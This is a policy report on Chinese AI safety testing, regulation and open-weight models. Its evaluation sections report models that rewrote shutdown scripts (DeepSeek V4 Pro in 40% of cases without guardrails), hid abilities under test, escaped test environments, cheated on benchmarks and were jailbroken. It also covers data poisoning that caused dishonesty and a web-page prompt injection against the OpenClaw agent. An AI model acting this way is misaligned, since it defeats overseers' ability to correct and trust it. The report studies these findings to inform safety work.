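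Membership is useful only to the extent that members can influence the organization's decisions. China proposed the organization, hosts its headquarters and has most of its technical expertise. Smaller members will find out how much influence they have when they ask for something Beijing does not want, such as a public comparison of Chinese and foreign models. It is too early to say how that would go, but it will depend partly on the voting and funding rules, and partly on whether countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa act together.

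A simpler benefit is access to AI. Many members cannot afford to train advanced models and have few people who can adapt existing ones. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, and his country already has a minister responsible for AI. Governments like his want skills and investment and will take them from several sources.

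Critics mainly worry that WAICO, although open, could in practice lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. SESEC raises this concern by comparing WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building and financing infrastructure abroad. Even without any pressure, officials might train on Chinese systems, buy the ones they know, and then write national rules to fit them. After a few years, switching to another supplier would mean retraining staff and rebuilding services, even if no treaty prevented it.

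WAICO's members are less of a bloc than this comparison suggests. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had already joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, the group linked to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that SESEC treats as WAICO's Western counterpart. Kenya works with the American and British institutes. Like China, the United States uses AI diplomacy to promote its own technology. A poor country may do best by joining every initiative on offer. Dependence is still a reasonable worry for members that have nobody able to assess the technology they are buying, so it matters whether WAICO's training covers testing.

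The objection to state-centered norms is harder to answer. Respect for national sovereignty in AI can protect a small country from rules imposed by a larger one, but it can also shield a government that uses AI to watch its critics. Several WAICO members have poor records on civil liberties. Defenders can point out that the UN Charter also rests on sovereignty, but the UN has human rights treaties and bodies that examine how governments treat their own people. WAICO has no known equivalent.

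Sovereignty also makes catastrophic risk harder to manage. Countries can trust each other's promises about dangerous models only if outsiders can check them, and a strong norm against interference gives every government a diplomatically acceptable reason to refuse. China has the most to lose from such checks because it has by far the most advanced models in the organization. If Beijing offered to let evaluators from other member countries examine a Chinese model before its release, it would give up some control, but the offer would do more for WAICO's credibility on safety than another few thousand training places.

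## Who in China tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and what have they found?

The most prominent public testers of Chinese AI models are CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. They have found that Chinese models can help people write attack code and troubleshoot some biological experiments, and that determined users can often get past the models' safeguards. Most of their published results cover models that were already available, so those findings came too late to keep a dangerous model from the public. CnAISDA's members include CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory, but it has no known tests of its own.

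| Tester | Who runs or pays for it | Models it can reach | What it measures | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Institute under the industry ministry | Open-weight models and those that companies register | Harmful content, resistance to attacks, coding, agents | Ratings and percentages, mostly without model names |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed | Chinese and foreign models already in use | Seven dangers, from cyberattacks to self-replication | Framework, technical reports, testing software |
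| Concordia AI | Independent organization that takes commissions | Models from 15 developers worldwide | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse; loss of control | Scores and trends, including for named models |
| Beijing-AISI | Supervised by the city government | Openly available agent software | Security of AI agents | An audit tool |
| Tsinghua University | State university | Openly available agent software | Security of AI agents | Research and frameworks |

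### One test, step by step

CAICT evaluated coding models in July 2025 and published the full results that November. Concordia AI summarized them in issue 24 of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

CAICT tested how often 15 open-source AI models make harmful mistakes when writing software, and whether they would help someone attack a computer. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. Anyone could download these models, so CAICT did not need special access.

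The testers then gave the models three kinds of task.

| Task | Example of misuse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Someone describes an attack in words and asks for the program | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Code to code | Someone asks the model to rewrite a program for a malicious purpose | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
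| Code to text | Someone asks the model to explain a program | Models made errors, but CAICT judged the potential for misuse to be lower |

Non-experts would produce working attack code in about 327 of every 1,000 attempts at the first task. CAICT also tried more advanced prompt attacks, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards, and the models rejected fewer than 40% of them.

On a four-level scale, CAICT rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. Neither Concordia AI nor ChinAI reports the cut-off scores, so it is hard to tell how close a typical medium-risk model came to a high rating. The evaluation covered both unintended mistakes and deliberate misuse, so two models could share a rating even if one mostly wrote buggy code and the other readily wrote malware.

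The 32.7% figure is worrying, but it does not show how much the models helped. Some of the non-experts might have found working attack code with a search engine. Measuring the added danger would take a comparison group that had internet access but no model.

The bigger limitation is that CAICT reported most of its results without naming the models. A company choosing among the 15 would learn that two were high risk, but not which two. Other researchers could not rerun the test on the worst models to check CAICT's findings, or check later whether the developer had fixed them. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, and it avoids giving attackers a list of the easiest models to abuse. But attackers can download open-weight models and test them, so the secrecy probably protects developers more than the public.

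### CAICT's changing priorities

CAICT has tested models regularly since April 2024. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, compared three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025 and found that CAICT's was clearly the most regularly updated. He attributes this partly to CAICT's work with the AI Industry Alliance, which persuades companies to take part.

CAICT's tests have changed considerably. Its first benchmark included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. Its results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, which means stating false things as fact. All 15 models in that round hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Ding concluded that the benchmark had shrunk, but later corrected himself because he had missed the coding tests.

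Some of CAICT's other findings from 2025 concern the content models produce more than catastrophic risks. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved "sensitive" categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. CAICT also reported that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. The seriousness of this threefold increase depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 3% would matter much less than one from 20% to 60%.

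In a November 2025 report, CAICT observed that foreign evaluations stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority because it would be very severe but seemed unlikely soon. The report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had earlier publicly stressed the importance of these risks.

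CAICT widened the scope of testing again on 10 February 2026, when it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. Issue 26 of *AI Safety in China* reports that the new version added "frontier safety", which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for AI agents and for industries such as energy and finance.

CAICT's published tests do not yet cover the full list. Its first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful text, but many were poor at refusing unsafe or malicious tasks, which is arguably worse in a system that can act. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks.

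Companies could register for the 2026 round, and CAICT planned to test their models in June and July, issue certificates and publicize the results. The tests on offer included the safety of coding models and AI smartphones. A certificate gives companies a commercial reason to take part, but a voluntary round can miss the developers with the most to hide. CAICT can test open-weight models without the developer signing up, as it did in 2025, but it can't do this for a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

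### Shanghai's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing comes closer to the British institute's. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, along with evaluations of Chinese and foreign models. Singer and colleagues, writing in AI Frontiers, called this a significant step forward because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to strategic deception or to chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. They still considered such work far less developed in China than in the United States and Britain.

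The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and "systemic" risks, which come from a mismatch between AI and existing institutions. The laboratory tests for seven specific dangers, according to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's own page:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical misuse;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- scheming, such as lying under pressure or deliberately doing badly on a test;
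- AI research and development outside human control;
- self-replication;
- collusion and fraud by groups of agents.

Unlike CAICT's ratings, the framework ties test results to actions developers should take. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks an intolerable danger. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone, where developers can deploy them routinely and keep monitoring them. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

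In the first round, every recent frontier model was in the green or yellow zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most did for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Separate results for each risk are more useful than a single grade because they show where developers need better safeguards and where testers need better tests.

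The laboratory has since released an update, F1.5, with newer models and harder tests. The laboratory found that recent reasoning models were much better at persuasion and manipulation than earlier ones, and that contaminating just 1% to 5% of a model's data was enough to make the model dishonest in unrelated areas. A company that adapts an open-weight model with carelessly chosen data could therefore make it less honest without noticing.

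For cyberattacks, the update used 17 complex scenarios from PACEbench, a test that the laboratory built with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In PACEbench, a model faces several computers, has to work out which are vulnerable, and may have to combine several attacks, whereas many older tests give it a single program with a known flaw. In the first tests, in 2025, seven frontier models managed some simple tasks but did much worse on networks of several machines. None got past a real defense such as a web application firewall, which filters out malicious traffic. Cyber abilities have improved quickly since then, so these results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

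The laboratory has also released DeepSight, a free set of testing tools. One part runs safety tests from more than 25 datasets, and the other helps diagnose why a model fails. Foreign evaluators can run the tools on models they choose, so they don't have to trust the laboratory's own scores. Of the Chinese work described here, DeepSight is probably the most useful outside China.

The laboratory's safety maturity model rates organizations' safety practices. A test of a developer's current model could find it fairly safe but miss that the developer has no plan for what to do if the next one is dangerous. Maturity ratings may also become part of national standards. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 created in March 2026, and TC260 listed "maturity assessment" among its priorities for the year.

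### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track changes that one-off tests miss. It covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks, according to Concordia AI's own *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

The platform gives each model a capability score, which measures what it could help someone do, and a safety score, which measures how well it refuses dangerous requests or behaves honestly. The overall "risk index" depends on both, because a weak model that answers every question about pathogens may be less dangerous than a highly capable one that answers half of them. Concordia AI pays particular attention to models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe.

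The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found record risk in all four fields it covered. Over a year, the highest risk index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, which helps explain the rise.

The biological results were among the most worrying. Four models outperformed human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Safeguards had not kept up. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused less than 20%. A score on written questions does not show that a novice could make a pathogen, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. But a model that is good at troubleshooting could help someone who already has some of these.

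Concordia AI found that the GPT and Claude model families, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had consistently low risk in all four fields. Models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax showed early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risks, followed by declines. The biological risk of Hunyuan models, from the Chinese developer Tencent, rose steeply.

According to Concordia AI, the report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safeguards against loss of control had stagnated. Developers can train a model fairly directly to refuse known kinds of dangerous requests. It is probably harder to train a model to be honest when lying would help it finish a task, and harder to verify that the training worked.

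Version 2.0 of the platform followed at WAIC on 19 July 2026. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The rise was much larger than the 17% to 50% increases in the first report. Some of it could come from changes to the platform, since a new version may use different tests or combine scores differently. Rerunning older models under the new method would show how much of the increase was real.

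### The DeepSeek assessment

The most detailed Chinese study of a single named model is Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek commissioned. It was published on 26 November 2026, fifteen weeks after the model's release if the "0813" in its name means 13 August. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, which let it send requests to the model but not examine its inner workings. It also tested the previous version, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol for comparison.

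| Danger | Finding for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help users find and exploit flaws, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological misuse | Beats human baselines on some tests; may help with laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical misuse | Knows a lot of chemistry, but is not the strongest of the models tested |
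| Manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids harmful persuasion more often, but still less than other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long periods |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best proprietary and open-weight models. Its safeguards were a bigger problem, because its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods to its responses. Adding guardrails (protections outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers) made it 18 to 47 points more robust, with the largest gain for biological risks. With guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

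The most striking result came from a test in which the model could edit the script that would shut it down. It rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. This sounds like the loss of control that Yao and Zeng have warned about, but Concordia AI advises caution because the model often recognized that it was being tested. It might have behaved better because it was being watched, or worse because it treated the shutdown as part of a game.

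The difference between 40% and 12% matters especially for open-weight models. DeepSeek can put guardrails on its own service, but people who run the weights themselves can omit those guardrails. They can also retrain the model to remove its remaining safeguards. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, warns that models altered in this way could make it easier to obtain or recreate dangerous biological material. Concordia AI's API tests did not cover retraining, so they probably understate what a skilled attacker could do.

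Concordia AI also checked whether the test scores were misleading, either because the model had already seen the questions in training or because it had cheated. The model sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the testing environment, though it found few exact shortcuts. These checks are fairly good scientific practice, and Concordia AI published them along with results that its client might not have liked.

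Still, Concordia AI has an unusual number of roles in this field. It helped write the Shanghai framework, runs its own monitor, takes commissions from a developer it monitors, and writes the newsletter that many foreigners rely on to judge CAICT. In October 2026 its staff briefed technical employees at OpenAI's headquarters (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*). The EU's AI Office also chose it as one of 20 organizations for a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. These contacts give it expertise, but also an interest in showing that Chinese safety work is serious and growing. Its test results are more reliable evidence than its general assessments of the field, because other evaluators can rerun many of the same benchmarks.

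### Testing AI agents

Beijing-AISI and Tsinghua have done their most visible work on the security of AI agents. Interest in agent security grew in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, spread quickly in China. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent leak data.

Beijing-AISI built a tool for auditing OpenClaw's security. Tsinghua and Ant Group developed a five-layer framework for protecting OpenClaw throughout its life cycle. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found a vulnerability, disclosed it and provided a patch.

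The patch is modest but unusually clear evidence of safety capacity, because the researchers both found a problem and offered a fix. It can also protect users outside China, since the software is openly available. But a software flaw is much easier to fix than a model's tendency to deceive people.

### Do foreign tests agree?

American tests give a broadly similar picture of DeepSeek's safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI, a US government center, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around safeguards. The American models it used for comparison complied with 8%. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization, also found stronger safeguards in American models in its first monitoring report, from about the same time. It tested models against 31 jailbreak methods, and only the GPT and Claude families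 consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

Another American source is *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to a Chinese translation on Huxiu, it found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. It also found that Chinese models were weaker than American ones on cyber tests, but improving quickly. Concordia AI reached similar conclusions about the much newer V4 Pro, which beat some human baselines in biology and trailed the best models at cyberattacks. Their agreement makes the findings more credible because they had opposing incentives: the think tank was arguing that Chinese AI threatens American security, while Concordia AI was working for DeepSeek.

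The exact numbers are not comparable, for several reasons:

- The testers used different models. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, and Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was substantially safer than even its immediate predecessor.
- CAISI's 94% is a share of requests, while Concordia AI's 40 to 65 points are falls in a safety score.
- A fixed jailbreak is easier to defend against than an attacker who keeps adjusting, so a newer model could pass the first test and fail the second.
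- Guardrails can change the result greatly, as the shutdown test showed. Someone testing bare weights and someone testing a protected service could reach very different conclusions about the same model, and both be right.

The two countries disagree about what counts as a fault in political content. CAISI measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives and counted this against them. Chinese evaluations give higher scores for complying with official values, so the same answer could raise a model's score in China and lower it in the United States. Better testing methods would not settle this disagreement, but it need not affect tests of cyberattack or biology abilities, for which both countries' evaluators already use some of the same benchmarks.

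### Papers, people and money

Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) identified 11 key research groups and counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous half-year. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia later counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, by which time it had identified 28 key groups. Monthly output therefore almost quadrupled in about two years. The first figure is a six-month average and the later ones are for single months, but that difference doesn't explain such a large increase.

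These papers cover much more than tests for dangerous abilities, and their number is a poor measure of their quality. The counts also do not measure how many people work on AI safety full time. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, where professors and students may also work on other subjects. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten, so the field does not depend on a single institution.

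Funding is harder to estimate. Nick Corvino, who writes about Chinese AI safety for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that independent researchers have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs. Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but these figures do not include a separate amount for AI safety. Foreign nonprofits cannot easily fund this work, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. Commercial testers need customers who will pay for safety.

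State institutions and universities therefore do most of the work, alongside a few other organizations such as Concordia AI. State funding can keep a laboratory running for years, which matters for tests that have to be repeated with every new model. It is less suited to supporting criticism of the state's own priorities or of companies that ministries are trying to promote. People from CAICT, which tests models, wrote its 2025 report on AI safety governance together with people from its industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry.

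## Must Chinese developers act on safety findings?

Chinese developers must act on findings about illegal or politically sensitive content, because the CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. No known Chinese law requires them to test a model for catastrophic risk before release, or to hold back a model that fails. In 2026, some developers delayed or changed models that were good at hacking, apparently by choice.

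### What the law requires

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice, this requirement applies to nearly every general-purpose chatbot.

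A technical document that TC260 published in February 2024 explains how to do the assessment. The developer builds a bank of test questions, mostly about content. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample from a separate bank of questions that it should not answer.

These thresholds make sense for political content, where a filter can catch the occasional bad answer, but they would be far too loose for biological weapons. A model that answers one dangerous question in twenty could still help an attacker who keeps rewording the question.

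The same document told providers to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and for models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. So Chinese standard-setters were aware of these dangers by early 2024 but set no pass mark for any of them.

The measures also don't cover companies that only use a model internally or, arguably, those that only publish weights for others to run. But most large Chinese developers also offer a chatbot in China, and that service is subject to the CAC's review.

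China has added other binding rules since then.

| Rule | In force since | What it requires | Test for catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling rules for AI-generated content | September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video | No |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | The state is to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and assessment | No; the clause gives developers no specific duty |
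| Registration of AI technology exports | October 2026 | Companies must register before they transfer or license listed AI technology abroad | No |

The CAC also published draft rules in December 2025 for AI companions that imitate a human personality. The rules mainly address emotional dependence and suicide risk among users, which are serious harms but not catastrophic in the sense used here.

Two groups of legal scholars want to add the missing duty. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has outlined a fourth version of its model AI law, which would require developers to monitor and assess extreme risks and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures, according to AI Safety in China. A second group, centered on the China University of Political Science and Law, has called for safety standards for frontier technology and for accountability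 when extreme risks materialize. Both are academic proposals. In November 2026 the NDRC promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That promise makes a law more likely but does not yet oblige developers to do anything.

American developers have no federal duty to run such tests either. Since January 2026, California has required the largest ones to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but they don't need the state's approval to launch a model. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its open-source exemptions don't cover these models, and it applies to any company that puts one on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot may therefore have a clearer legal duty to test for catastrophic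 risk under EU law than under Chinese law, although the EU could struggle to enforce it against a company with no European office.

### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most explicit official Chinese text on these dangers, but it has no legal force. It describes models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities after recognizing a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The preface adds that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads.

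The framework's principles include keeping AI under human control and acting promptly against risks to human survival. But they also make innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). They propose only to "actively study" common guidelines on catastrophic risk, so a developer could follow this wording without running any new tests.

Such a document can still become compulsory in practice, in four steps:

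1. A law or regulation creates a general duty, such as carrying out a security assessment.
2. TC260 writes a document that explains what a proper assessment contains.
3. The CAC and its local offices use that document when they review companies' filings.
4. A developer that ignores the document cannot get through the review, so it cannot launch its service to the Chinese public.

The content tests of February 2024 took this route. They were formally technical guidance, but companies had to meet them to launch a chatbot. A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. "Recommended" is a formal category in Chinese standards, as opposed to "mandatory", and the label is a poor guide to whether a regulator will accept anything else.

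Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the same mechanism when state television asked why companies would follow Framework 3.0. Wen said the framework is not compulsory, but regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The CAC, one of those regulators, guided the work on the framework, and its data and technology center helped write it, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported.

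Europe uses a similar method. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act. However, the European code covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while the Chinese filing tests are mostly about content.

Extending the Chinese tests to catastrophic risk would require a standard for measuring that risk, and TC260's AI safety working group is the obvious body to write one. AI Safety in China lists vice-chairs from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police ministry research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The group therefore includes both testers and security agencies, unlike CnAISDA. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier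 risks in advance".

Four days later, TC260 published priorities that were more immediate. The six were maturity assessment, human-like companions, agents, guardrails, data protection, and grading the security of AI applications. Work on agents and guardrails could reduce the risk of loss of control or misuse, but none of the six is specifically about testing for dangerous biological or chemical knowledge.

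China can regulate AI quickly when it wants to. The CAC published a first draft of the labeling rules in September 2024, and the final rules took effect a year later, along with a mandatory technical standard. Writing labels into a file is much easier than measuring whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, which takes specialists, secret test material and some agreement on what counts as too dangerous. Even so, the working group could start from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines. The CAC would still have to make passing such a test a condition of launch.

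### What companies have promised

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 explaining at what point a model's risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that point. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the first Chinese signer, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

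AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled the commitments by autumn 2025, and called compliance elsewhere "patchy". Several large American developers had published frameworks by then, but they wrote their own thresholds and could revise them, so publication mainly gave outsiders a standard to judge them against.

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages, released a set of Chinese commitments that closely mirrored the Seoul text. The 17 signers included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. CAICT reissued the commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation. DeepSeek was no longer among the signers.

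DeepSeek's absence from the signatories was awkward for CnAISDA, since DeepSeek was then China's best-known AI company. But it is weak evidence about DeepSeek's safety practices, because signatures have been a poor guide to what Chinese developers do. In 2026 DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's outside assessment and gave up any right to veto the findings. The commitments seem to have led most signatories to do less than that. Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline and later delayed a model on safety grounds.

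Companies have continued to sign safety commitments. Thirteen endorsed a set covering AI agents in early February 2026, shortly before the authorities warned about the agent OpenClaw. These commitments have no known penalties for breaking them, and neither does the accord that American companies signed at the White House that September. An industry alliance run by a ministry's research institute may apply more informal pressure than a trade association, but such pressure leaves little public evidence.

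The best-developed Chinese framework for frontier risks comes from a state-backed laboratory, not from one of the companies that promised to write one. If a company published its framework, outsiders would know in advance which test result should stop a release.

### What companies did in 2026

Z.ai is the clearest case of a Chinese developer acting on a safety finding. On 14 August 2026 it warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards with security partners it had vetted. It also published the model's scores on the hacking benchmarks CyberGym and ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

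*The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) counts this staged release and Z.ai's billion-dollar bet on interpretability among the most significant frontier safety steps by a Chinese developer so far. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

The delay passes the fourth test of safety capacity, because a finding about danger changed a release. But the company made the finding itself and alone decided how to respond. Two weeks is enough for partners to patch some of the flaws the model can find, but not flaws discovered later. People who download the weights can also remove any safeguards Z.ai added. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organizations to register before using the models best at hacking, and this requirement has no end date. That is easier for companies that keep their weights private.

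Moonshot, another Beijing developer, tried to make the model itself less dangerous. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. It kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

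For an open-weight model, keeping out hacking knowledge is a better approach than training the model to refuse. A user can remove a refusal fairly easily, but to restore knowledge the model never learned, an attacker has to collect the data and train the model on it. The protection has limits, because much of hacking is reading and writing code well. Outside testers could check whether the removal worked by comparing K3.1 Pro with its predecessor, both as released and after retraining the two models on hacking data.

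Moonshot also said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is the closest thing to a public threshold from a Chinese company in 2026. But the threshold rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. If the frontier includes American models available only to registered users, Moonshot could release equally capable weights to anyone while staying within that threshold.

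Concordia AI's October newsletter reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department. The department could have more lasting influence than its counterparts at Z.ai or Moonshot, because ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and can change or withdraw them after launch. If the department delayed a launch, that would be better evidence of its influence than the fact that it exists.

These cases are about hacking, where the danger is easy to demonstrate and the first victims could be Chinese companies and ministries. None of them involved a biological finding or a sign of deception. They happened within about ten weeks of each other, while the commerce ministry was already discussing limits on the most advanced models. The companies may have acted partly to show that they could regulate themselves, a motive American developers share.

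### Open weights: the hard case

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for web interface coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China (2026). The next day Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July.

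Chinese regulators could have tried to stop this release and evidently chose not to. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains the choice mainly by China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Open weights let developers around the world improve Chinese models for free, and let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to those models. Ministries, banks and the military can also run an open model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off.

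Companies have their own reasons to release open weights. Scientific American reported that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Open weights let other firms host the model. An open release also attracts investors and talent, according to Tech Policy Press. A Zhipu executive told ChinaTalk that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's online service, so Zhipu had to be open to enter that market. But Alibaba, which publishes most of its Qwen models, kept Qwen 3 Max closed.

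Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders find their safety mechanisms hard to audit. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, argues that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks, which would put the burden of proof on developers before release.

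Chinese scholars have proposed several versions of such a rule:

- Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers would file basic open-source technology with a regulator, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed.
- Huang Li wants a list of models that nobody may open, including any that could help work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons.
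- Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University propose a permanent center to assess the risks of open-source AI, with tiers that depend on a model's abilities and on how widely it could spread. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in abilities could change this quickly.

Huang's proposal targets catastrophic risk most directly. Chen's top tier could easily end up protecting valuable technology, whether or not it is dangerous. All three proposals depend on tests good enough to sort the models. *Red Lines* (CNAS, 2026) warns that some judgments may be wrong without reliable measurements, and that an open model missed by a poorly set threshold spreads worldwide.

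### The export controls of October 2026

In early July the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS, the options went as far as barring public release. The result on 16 October was much milder.

The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), opened the list to comments until 15 November. It also required companies, with immediate effect, to register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad or transfer control of them to a foreign owner.

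| Activity | Treatment under the October proposals |
|---|---|
| Exporting technology for AI-driven creation and mutation of malware | Ban |
| Exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data | Ban |
| Exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restriction; license needed |
| Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Restriction; easier terms if the Chinese company controls the servers |
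| Publishing restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic license, in most cases granted as soon as the company reports the release |
| Offering a model abroad through an app, website or API | Not covered |
| Technology already in the public domain | Not covered |

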